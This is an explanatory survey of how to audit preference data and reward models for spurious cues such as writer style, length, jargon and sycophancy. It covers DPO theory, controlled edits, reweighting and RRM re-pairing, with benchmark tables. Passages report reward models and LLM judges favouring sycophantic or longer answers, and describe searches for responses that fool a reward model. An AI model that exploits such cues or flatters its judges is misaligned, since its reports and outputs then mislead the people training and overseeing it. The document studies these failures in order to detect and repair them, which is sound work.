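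Identifying the writer is harder when the candidate models are closely related. Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 59.8% on four sizes of Qwen2.5 (chance is 25%) and 63.1% on the 14-billion and 32-billion versions alone (chance is 50%). It could barely distinguish responses one model wrote with different sampling settings (at most 59.6%). Two samples from one model under the same instructions, as in subset A, therefore contain almost no trace of the writer that could predict the label.

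The classifier should learn from text outside the preference pairs where possible. If one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, identifying the writer is the same task as predicting the label, so a classifier trained on those pairs would only repeat the response-only test.

There is a mathematical reason to expect DPO to use whatever such a classifier can find. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. They prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

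π(y|x) ∝ (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β) × π_ref(y|x)

The ideal DPO model's implicit reward is log(π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Suppose that model A writes every chosen response and model B every rejected one. A perfect classifier that sees equal numbers from each would compute the log-odds that A wrote a response as log(π_A(y|x) / π_B(y|x)). The ideal DPO reward for these pairs is therefore the output of an ideal writer classifier, apart from the prompt-only term.

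If A's answers are more accurate than B's, such a reward will often favour the more accurate answer. But it weights accuracy and A's usual opening in the same way, by how well each distinguishes A's answers from B's.

The training loss can give an early warning of this. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could easily separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. When the policy wrote both responses and a reward model chose between them, the loss started high and fell slowly.

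### An earlier case with machine-written endings

Researchers met the same problem in multiple-choice tests before preference training became common. For *SWAG* (2018), Zellers, Bisk and colleagues collected 113,000 descriptions of moments in videos, each with four possible continuations. The right continuation came from the video's captions, and a language model wrote the three wrong ones. A model could therefore find the answer by spotting the human-written text.

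They responded with adversarial filtering. For each question they generated many wrong endings, then trained classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. In the rest of the data, they replaced the generated endings that the classifiers easily identified with others that the classifiers missed. They repeated this with new splits until the classifiers did little better than chance.

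The filter worked only against the classifiers used in it. BERT appeared within months and scored about 87% on SWAG, close to human accuracy. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues hid the description of the scene and found that BERT still chose the right ending about 75% of the time, keeping about 80% of its above-chance accuracy. They built a new dataset with a stronger text generator and used BERT in the filter. BERT scored below 50% on the new dataset, while people scored above 95%.

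An auditor could filter rejected responses in the same way. But the rejected response that is hardest to tell from the chosen one may be just as good, so someone has to check that the preference label is still correct.

### Same-writer and different-writer pairs

Recognising the writer can't help a reward model choose between two responses by the same writer. An auditor can therefore compare the model's accuracy on same-writer and different-writer pairs. Much higher accuracy on different-writer pairs may mean that the model relies on recognising the writer. However, two samples from one model are often close in quality, so same-writer pairs can be harder even for a good judge. A fair comparison needs similar quality gaps in both sets, such as one correct and one incorrect answer in every pair.

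Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *RewardBench 2* while building a benchmark of factual accuracy. A reward model had to find the one accurate answer among four. Two language models had to agree on which answer was accurate. In some versions all four answers came from the same model, and in others from a mixture. The researchers found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Mixing writers doesn't seem to make a test easier when the writer doesn't determine the label.

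Training sets often tie the label to the writer. Besides the two versions of their Gemma and Mistral pairs, Huang and Goyal made pairs in which one model wrote both responses and a reward model labelled them. They also trained a second policy, LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. Before training, these were 12.6% for LLaMA-2-7B and 14.2% for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

| Writers of the pair | Label | Average edit distance | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
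|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | Reward model | 427 and 434 | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma only | Reward model | 370 | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral only | Reward model | 526 | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 542 | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Gemma always wins | 542 | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. Huang and Goyal combine it with two other quantities in a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is worth learning:

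DCRM = (σ(m) − ½) / (e + p + 1)

Here m is the margin from a separate reward model, e is the edit distance, and p is the gap between the untrained policy's log-probabilities for the two responses. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, average DCRM was highest for pairs the model wrote itself and lowest for the fixed labels. Across many training sets, DCRM correlated with improvement at 0.59. The two distances alone correlated nearly as strongly, at −0.51 and −0.55.

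The results favour same-writer pairs, but the comparison isn't quite even. Huang and Goyal took the best and worst of five samples for each same-writer pair, whereas the mixed pairs had only one sample from each model. The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison, since only the labels differ. DCRM also relies on a reward model for its margin. If that model gives higher scores to one writer's style, DCRM will count the style as quality.

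### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for reliance on the writer by finding pairs that a reward model gets right only after training on them. They used human choices from two datasets, PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, and Community Alignment, where one model wrote them all. From each dataset they drew 25 overlapping subsets, with every pair in 20 of them, and trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on each subset. They kept each person's pairs in the same subsets so that a reward model couldn't learn someone's taste from some pairs and apply it to the held-out ones.

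They define a pair's counterfactual memorization as

average P(recorded label) when the pair was in training − average P(recorded label) when it was held out

If the reward models give the recorded label an average probability of 0.9 when trained on a pair and 0.4 when not, the pair scores 0.5. A score near zero can mean that the models get the pair right either way or wrong either way, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

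To explain the scores, they described how the two responses in each pair differed, using 84 features such as length, politeness and refusal, along with the datasets' own records. They trained a small neural network to predict the scores from these descriptions, then used a standard method (SHAP) to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

In PRISM, the source model was the strongest determinant of all three quantities. Its average contribution to predicted memorization was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the strength of the user's preference and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models seem to have predicted preferences from which model wrote each response and memorized the exceptions. When users rejected a response from a usually preferred model, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on.

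Guessing by writer was often reasonable, because the reward models ranked the 21 models much as users did (a rank correlation above 0.8). The source model alone explained only 2% of the variation in memorization, compared with 21% for the strength of preference. It seems to matter mainly in combination with other features, so calling it the "strongest determinant" overstates its role.

The reward models also did worse on pairs in which both responses came from the same model, even after training on such pairs. Losing a useful cue would explain this, but so might the way PRISM was collected. Users compared different models only at the start of a conversation, and the winning model then wrote both responses to each later message. An auditor who compares same-writer and different-writer pairs in PRISM is therefore also comparing responses to later messages with responses to first messages.

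Community Alignment has only one source model, but Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized an artifact of how people were recruited. Memorization was high for pairs from people with no more than a secondary education, even though their English and topics were similar to other users'. Almost all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education.

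This conclusion is less secure because the wave and the education level nearly coincide. A cue shared by the whole wave should also have helped the reward models with its held-out members, since most of the others were in the training data. But the models did poorly on the held-out members, which looks more like they memorized individual choices they couldn't otherwise predict.

The study shows that reward models can use the writer as a cue, but because people labelled both datasets, it doesn't show that augmentation added this cue to the data. The researchers also didn't edit responses to change their apparent writer, so the results are only associations. The PRISM findings hold for a reward model three times larger.

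### New writers and reversed pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on writers left out of training. The auditor removes every pair that includes a given writer's response, trains a reward model on the rest, and tests it on the removed pairs. The auditor also trains a second model on the same number of pairs, with some of that writer's responses included. If the second model does much better, its accuracy depends on having seen that writer.

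The held-out writer must differ enough from the others. Sun and colleagues' classifier could hardly tell the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 apart, so responses from one would be a poor test of a reward model trained on responses from the other. In subset C, leaving out either writer would remove every pair, so the auditor would need a third model to damage a few hundred new responses.

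A reward model can also favour a writer before any training on preference data. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them. Each group ranked its own family's answers higher than the other groups did. This bias was small but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models trained on the same preference data. An auditor can account for this bias by repeating the main tests with a reward model built on a different base model.

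*CHARM* (2025) describes a similar bias in five popular reward models. The reward models mostly gave higher average scores to chat models that did better in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, but they scored some chat models higher than their Arena results justified. The scores and votes come from different sets of prompts, so part of this mismatch may reflect real differences in quality.

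The most direct test uses pairs in which the better answer came from the writer whose answers are usually worse. In mathematics, for example, these could be problems that the weaker model solved and the stronger one got wrong. If a is the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs and b is its accuracy on reversed pairs of similar difficulty, then (a + b)/2 estimates its accuracy when the writer doesn't predict which answer is better, and (a − b)/2 measures how much the writer shifts that accuracy. If a is 90% and b is 60%, these are 75% and 15 percentage points.

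For subset C, the auditor could find responses in which the main model made a mistake and ask the second model to correct them. Someone has to confirm each correction. The edited copy would then be the better response, and a reward model that had learned to avoid signs of editing would score below 50%. Swapping the labels on ordinary pairs instead would only mark worse answers as better.

### When another writer's answers help

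This doesn't mean developers should discard every pair with two writers. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to grade five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst, then trained an eight-billion-parameter policy on different combinations. When the worst response was always rejected, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best increased the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, the grade of the rejected one made little difference (33.6% to 36.5%).

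When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and widened the quality gap between them and the rejected ones, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, so a larger gap did not explain the gain. If a stronger model can write better answers than the policy can, the benefit of using them as chosen responses may outweigh the harm from their stylistic cue.

But Pan and colleagues measured general abilities, and the cue may do harm elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of writers hardly affected average scores on five general benchmarks. They then trained policies on pairs built from safety prompts and counted how often the policies gave clearly harmful answers to 100 requests designed to elicit them. Policies trained only on their own responses, ranked by a reward model, were consistently the safest. Those trained on pairs that a reward model picked from several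 models' responses were less safe, and those trained on fixed pairs of an outside response and the policy's own were the least safe.

Wang and colleagues blame surface differences between the chosen and rejected responses, but the fixed labels may be partly responsible. The policies had already been through safety training, so some of their responses were probably good refusals, and a fixed pairing marks these as rejected. Fixed labels can't explain why the pools also did worse than the policy's own responses, since a reward model labelled both.

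Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem at the video platform Bilibili in *Index SLM Technical Report*. To teach a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests, they first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. This inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget earlier training. They then instructed the model to write the refusals itself, and report that these taught it to refuse unsafe requests without either side effect. They give no refusal rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

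Their explanation is that the model assigned the human refusals very low probability, so DPO had to change the model a great deal to make them likely. Their published example suggests another possibility. The prompt asks how to create a computer virus. The human refusal apologises and invites another question without mentioning viruses, while the model's own refusal names the request. Training on refusals that fit any prompt could easily teach a policy to refuse regardless of the prompt.

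Text from another writer is both easy to recognise and improbable under the policy, so we can't tell from these comparisons which property causes the harm. Pairs written entirely by one outside model help separate the two, because the text may still be improbable but the writer can't reveal the label. In Huang and Goyal's results, Gemma-only pairs worked slightly better for LLaMA-3.2-1B than its own responses did, but much worse for LLaMA-2-7B. So both properties may matter, and how much may depend on the policy.

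### The damaged copies in subset C

For subset C, the auditor trains a classifier to tell the main model's originals from the second model's damaged copies, one response at a time. The classifier is right 87% of the time on held-out prompts. This result adds little to the response-only score of 88%, because every damaged copy is also a rejected response. It still doesn't show whether the classifier relies on traces of the editing or on the errors themselves.

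To separate them, the auditor passes both responses in each pair through the same rewriter, a third model instructed to rephrase the text and keep its content. The existing full-input reward model then scores the rewritten pairs, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 63%.

The fall shows that the reward model depended heavily on something that rewriting changes. It doesn't prove that this was the editing, because the rewriter may also have undone the damage. If a damaged recipe says to boil an egg for 90 minutes, a capable model may simply write 9. Suppose the reward model is still right 90% of the time when the error survives, and guesses when it doesn't. Corrections in 67.5% of the pairs would then explain the whole fall:

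0.325 × 90% + 0.675 × 50% = 63%

The auditor can check a few hundred rewritten pairs by hand to see how often the error survived. If the rewriter had corrected the error in only 20% of them, accuracy on the rest would be about 66%, and the corrections would explain little of the fall. The reward model might also do badly because rewritten text is unfamiliar. Rewriting subset A in the same way provides a control, since accuracy there should stay near 68% if unfamiliar text isn't the problem.

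Judging the errors may not account for all of the remaining 63% either. Sun and colleagues could identify the original model with over 90% accuracy even after another model paraphrased or translated its responses, so some traces of the second model may survive.

A reward model that really detects the errors in C may still be less useful on ordinary answers. All the errors in C were made by models told to make them, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes that models make naturally than with instructed ones.

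## Measuring how far a reward model relies on a cue

Most of the tests so far show only that a cue is available. To find out whether a trained reward model uses it, the auditor can make a controlled edit, which changes one feature of a response and is meant to leave everything else the same. For example, if the auditor rewrites a bulleted answer as plain sentences with the same content and the reward drops, the model was rewarding the bullets.

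In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, which earlier work had tried to remove. They also found new biases related to answer order and towards the styles of particular models.

### Shift and flip

Suppose the auditor edits the chosen response in each pair. Two numbers describe the effect:

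margin shift = margin before the edit − margin after the edit

flip rate = pairs whose margin goes from positive to negative / pairs whose margin was positive before the edit

If the chosen response's reward is 1.2 higher than the rejected response's before the edit and 0.3 lower after it, the shift is 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5, and the preference flips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the chosen response is preferred falls from 77% to 43%. The edit doesn't change the rejected response, so its reward cancels out and the shift equals the drop in the chosen response's reward.

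The flip rate doesn't always track the size of the shifts, because it also depends on how close the pairs were to begin with. A pair with a margin of 5 can lose 1.5 without flipping, whereas a pair with a margin of 0.1 flips if it loses 0.2. Rewards have no fixed unit, so the auditor should divide shifts by the standard deviation of the margins before comparing models. It helps to compute both the average size of the shifts and their signed average. Almost any rewording moves the reward a little, which makes the average size positive, but random movements cancel out in the signed average.

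### When an edit changes more than one thing

The main objection to this method is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. A language model that removes the jargon from an answer may also shorten it and drop a qualification, and the shift in reward then reflects all three changes. Sometimes it is almost impossible to change one property alone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and conciseness, which rarely occur together because a complete answer often needs some elaboration. An auditor who halves the length of a complete answer will probably remove useful content, and the lower reward may be deserved.

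In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using film reviews, where starting with a vowel shouldn't affect the score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change how it started. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel seemed to have lowered its score by 2 points.

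Their remedy is to rewrite the response again, restoring the feature, and to compare the two rewrites:

effect of the feature = r(feature removed, then restored) − r(feature removed)

The second rewrite of that review started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, which gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

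Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the edit, and they must add to the reward without interacting with the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model tends to add claims when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so those side effects won't cancel.

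An auditor can also have people check a sample of the edits for unintended changes. A neutral rewrite, which rephrases the response but keeps the feature, shows how much of the shift comes from rewriting alone. Repeating the edits with another developer's model helps rule out effects specific to one model.

In the invented dataset, the auditor takes 500 held-out pairs from subset B in which the user's profile is irrelevant to the question. The reward model ranks 470 of them correctly. When an editor removes the personal details from the chosen responses, 216 of the 470 preferences (46%) flip. A neutral rewrite flips only 33 (7%).

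A flip rate of 46% probably means that the details decided nearly all of these preferences. Without the details, the two answers are ordinary samples from the same model, and there is no general reason to expect either to be better. A reward model with nothing else to go on would still prefer the chosen response about half the time, so even complete reliance on the details would flip only about half of the preferences.

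### Five features compared with human judgments

Whether a reward model is wrong to favour a feature depends on what people would choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites, as in the method of Reber and colleagues. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, which needed specialist knowledge.

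They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority of people's

The four reward models tested have 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Their miscalibration, averaged over the five features, was 39.4%.

A high skew isn't necessarily a fault. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, which is closer to an even split, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. A model can give length little reward on average and still favor it much more than people do, which may help to explain why Reber and colleagues concluded that reward models'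 length bias could be mainly an artifact of naive measurement.

The results for jargon show why both measures are needed. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, miscalibration would be about 49% (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). It was actually above 50%, so the models agreed with people on these pairs no more often than would be expected by chance.

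Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

The human judgments are a noisy standard, particularly for length. Reported agreement on length is 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so only about one pair in six can have had a unanimous vote. Three coin tosses would all match one time in four, although people could also answer "Tie", which makes unanimity less likely. Some of the measured miscalibration must come from disagreement among people, which no reward model could remove.

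Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to see where the biases came from. When only one response was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that training amplifies small imbalances in the data.

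That is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The largest imbalance they quote is for structure, where the models' preferences matched people's most closely, and the imbalance for jargon is slight. They also didn't train the same models on data with different imbalances, so some of these preferences may come from the base models.

### Retraining on edited pairs

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, keeping the original chosen response as the chosen one. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, with extra pairs from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

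| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had favoured structure and sycophancy no more than people did, so training against these features could only make the models favour them too little. An auditor should compare a reward model's skew with human choices before deciding that a feature needs repair.

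The new pairs also contain their own cue. GPT-4o rewrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones, much like the damaged copies in subset C, so a reward model could learn to score GPT-4o's rewrites lower. The test wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair. The same GPT-4o instructions also produced both the training and test edits, so some of the gain on jargon may be limited to the way GPT-4o writes jargon. Edits by a different model would settle both questions.

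### Giving sensitive pairs less weight

Controlled edits can also guide training without adding any pairs. In DynaCF, Liu and colleagues edit the chosen response of each pair in up to four ways (six for code) before training. Fixed rules strip headings and bullets, cut repeated sentences, neutralise confident phrases, or shorten a chosen response that is much longer than the rejected one. In mathematics and code, an edit must preserve every number.

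During training, the current reward model scores the original pair and its edited versions. A pair's sensitivity is

s = average size of the margin shift + μ × share of edited versions with a negative margin

where μ sets the penalty for a negative margin. The pair's loss is then multiplied by

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

A pair whose margin shifts by 0.2 and stays positive keeps a weight of 0.8. The pair whose margin went from 1.2 to −0.3 has a sensitivity of at least 1.5, so it gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

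Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with and without this weighting:

| Benchmark | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 91.3% → 91.1% | 90.3% → 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 41.3% → 50.0% | 49.8% → 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% → 73.1% | 72.2% → 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% → 85.5% | 86.9% → 87.5% |
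| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% → 66.1% | 67.9% → 68.0% |

The gains are largest on the Hard pairs, but the smaller model still reached only 50% there. This means it stopped systematically preferring the worse response without learning to pick the better one reliably. The larger model gained less on every overall score.

The timing of the measurement mattered a great deal. Computing the sensitivities once, before training, lowered the smaller model's overall score on RM-Bench to 66.4%, below ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and the full method, which keeps updating the sensitivities, gave 73.1%. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a list of sensitive pairs from one reward model as a permanent property of the dataset. Repeated scoring makes training take about 12% more computation.

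### The risk to hard but valid pairs

Down-weighting could suppress pairs that are difficult but correctly labelled. The μ term applies whenever the edited margin is negative, even if the original margin was already negative. Suppose the model ranks a valid pair wrongly, with a margin of −0.4, and an edit changes this to −0.5. The ranking hasn't flipped, but the pair still gets the full μ penalty. If μ were 0.5, its weight would be 0.4, while a pair whose margin went from 0.4 to 0.3 would have a weight of 0.9, even though the model has more to learn from the first pair.

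A pair whose large margin falls from 6 to 5 is still far from flipping, but the shift of 1 is enough to reduce its weight to the minimum. Some edits may also remove a useful sentence, because outside mathematics and code an edited response only needs a word overlap of 0.55 with the original.

Benchmark accuracy on Hard pairs rose, which suggests that the damage was limited. But Liu and colleagues also found that a small positive minimum weight worked better than a lower or higher one, so training on the sensitive pairs was still useful. They don't report how many of the down-weighted pairs the model had simply ranked wrongly.

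An auditor using the method can apply the penalty only when the original margin was positive, and scale the shifts by the spread of the margins. The auditor can then read a hundred of the lowest-weighted pairs to see whether they share a surface cue or are just difficult.

### Searching for cues nobody has named

All of these edits require a suspected cue, and one way to find candidates is to search the dataset itself. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for patterns that predict the label, including length thresholds and counts of list items, which an n-gram classifier can't express. On RewardBench 2, it found length and formatting cues without being told to look for them. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidates was significant, which could mean either that there was no cue or that the tool couldn't express it.

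A language model can also suggest possible cues by reading pairs that the reward model has ranked. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models describe behaviours that might explain each ranking, then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. GPT-4o's proposals changed the reward as predicted in both directions only 35% to 38% of the time. Models trained on the results of such edits reached 38% to 48%. More than half of the proposed explanations still failed, so an auditor should confirm each one with an edit before believing it.

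Other researchers look inside the reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies which of these features change when an edit flips a preference. The researchers had GPT-4o reword the parts of each response that most affected the score until the preference flipped, for up to 15 rounds. On harmlessness pairs that the reward models had ranked correctly, this flipped 31% to 53% of preferences, depending on the model. Adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one flipped 27% to 76%.

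These figures come from a search for damaging edits, so they aren't comparable with the flip rate of a single planned edit. Some of the edits may also have changed the quality of the answers. For example, a good answer becomes worse if it ends with a false warning about itself.

The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise altered pairs. For one reward model, the classifier detected GPT-4o's paraphrases with 94.6% accuracy using the autoencoder's features, but only 50.9% using the raw activity. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases, so it had probably learned some patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing as well as signs of an unstable preference. This is a reason to use more than one editor.

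They also tested whether the identified features caused the flips. In one reward model, suppressing the 200 features that paraphrasing had raised most restored 35.4% of the flipped preferences, but suppressing 200 random ones restored 34.8%. The method apparently hadn't found what made the model sensitive to paraphrase. It did better with the added warnings and endorsements, where suppressing the identified features restored 50.4%, against 27.0% for random ones, and the features also pointed to the added words.

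An auditor could use this method without naming the features in advance. They could list the features that change most when preferences flip, then read the text that activates them to discover a cue. But the classifier has to learn from altered examples, and the researchers leave detection without such examples to future work. For now, the method is better at describing a cue that an edit has already exposed than at finding a new one.

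Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for failures directly. They start with a policy trained to write good responses and let the reward model steer it towards low scores. At each step, they take the policy's k most likely next tokens and pick the one with the lowest value of

r(prompt, text so far + token) − α log π(token)

Here π(token) is the policy's probability for the token, and α controls how strongly the search favours fluent text. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens if α is positive.) The search should produce a good response to which the reward model gives a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, the method reverses the search and uses a policy trained on flipped labels.

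They kept the responses that made the reward model misrank a pair, added them to the training data with the presumed correct labels, and trained a new reward model. For one dataset, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy than the original ones when a language model padded, repeated or misspelled parts of the test responses, although they did slightly worse with capitalised words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but each figure comes from only 512 pairs, so both drops may be due to chance.

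The labels for the new pairs are reliable only if the policies wrote what they were trained to write. Pathmanathan and Huang used the responses without human checks, though they recommend collecting human preferences where possible. Their search also finds failures without explaining them, so an auditor would still have to read them, guess what they have in common, and test that guess with a controlled edit.

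## Repairing the data with mismatched prompts and ties

Controlled edits can show that a reward model relies on a cue, but the next model trained on the same data will probably learn it again. The easiest way to change the data, without writing new text, is to pair existing responses with other prompts or to label some response pairs as ties, which trains the model to prefer neither response. RRM ("robust reward model") uses both methods. Liu and colleagues released it in September 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

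### The argument for re-pairing

RRM starts from a diagram of what might cause a preference label. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, S, which measures how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact, A, such as a difference in length or formatting. S affects the label, and A may affect it too.

Ordinary pairs can't separate S from A if the better response is always the longer one. Liu and colleagues separate them in two ways. They keep two responses and change the prompt, which can reverse the label while every artifact stays the same. For example, a long recipe should beat a short note on tax if the user asks about dinner, but lose to it if the user asks about tax. They also keep an on-topic winner and vary the loser, so that the winner is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the loser.

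In practice, they shuffle the dataset twice and give each prompt the responses from two other prompts. Each prompt then has six candidates: its own chosen and rejected responses, and two more from each of the other prompts. Three rules set the labels:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither does, the pair is a tie.

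The second rule applies even to a response that lost its original comparison, on the assumption that it is still an acceptable answer.

### Fifteen pairs for one prompt

Six responses make 15 possible pairs. Liu and colleagues don't break them down by what a model needs to know to get them right, but the count follows from their rules:

| Responses in the pair | Pairs | Label | What a model must judge |
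|---|---|---|---|
| Both belong to the prompt | 1 | Original judgment | Quality |
| One belongs to the prompt | 8 | That one wins | Topic |
| Neither belongs to the prompt | 6 | Tie | Topic |

Like RMGAP's test pairs, the eight mismatched pairs give no advantage to a rule based only on the responses, even if it uses a cue that nobody has thought of. This is because, across the whole dataset, every response wins four of these pairs and loses four.

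But a model that checks only the topic is right on 14 of the 15 pairs. It picks the winner in all eight mismatched pairs, correctly treats the six ties as equal, and guesses only on the original pair. Once a model has learned to do this, learning to judge quality perfectly would reduce its average loss by at most 0.69/15, or about 0.05, compared with 0.69 on the original data alone.

Re-pairing can also strengthen a copying rule. This isn't a fault under RRM's diagram, because word overlap depends on the prompt and so belongs to the contextual signal, not the artifact.

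### What the filter changes

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets, which gives 9.8 million possible additions. They expected most of these to be too easy, so they first trained an ordinary reward model, based on Gemma-2-9b-it, that reads both responses together and estimates the probability that one is better. They used it to score a random half of the additions and kept those where its estimate was off by at least 20 percentage points. These were mismatched pairs where the model gave the on-topic response a probability of 80% or less, and ties where it gave either response at least 70%. About 1.7 million additions remained, for a total of 2.4 million training pairs.

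The filter reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It raises the original judgments' share of the data from 7% to 29%, and learning quality could now reduce the loss by 0.20 instead of 0.05. The remaining mismatched pairs are also more useful, because they include those where an off-topic response nearly won, perhaps because it was longer. This may explain why chosen responses in the filtered data are slightly shorter on average than rejected ones, even though the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs.

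However, all 1.7 million additions still get their labels from topic alone. The filter also tends to keep wrongly labelled pairs, because a good model's predictions will conflict with wrong labels. For example, a refusal written for one dangerous request may be a better answer to another dangerous request than that second request's originally rejected reply.

### Benchmark results

RRM raised the average score on RewardBench for both sizes of model that Liu and colleagues trained, with the largest gains on Chat Hard:

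| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, ordinary | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| 9 billion parameters, RRM | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |
| 2 billion parameters, ordinary | 96.49 | 42.54 | 72.70 | 72.30 | 71.01 |
| 2 billion parameters, RRM | 97.21 | 49.01 | 72.71 | 70.08 | 72.25 |

Many Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a test set in which the worse response often answers a different but related instruction. RRM's added data trains the model to recognize almost exactly this kind of mismatch, so the gain on Chat Hard is weaker evidence of better quality judgments than its size suggests.

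Liu and colleagues suggest that the Reasoning score fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. Another possible reason is that the answer format in RewardBench's mathematics pairs reveals which solution is correct. A reward model that relied less on formatting would lose accuracy on those pairs even though it had improved.

They also used the nine-billion-parameter reward models to train Gemma-2-9b-it and to select among its responses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, with and without adjustment for length. ODIN, included for comparison, trains a reward model with separate scores for length and quality.

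| Reward model and use | Length-adjusted win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
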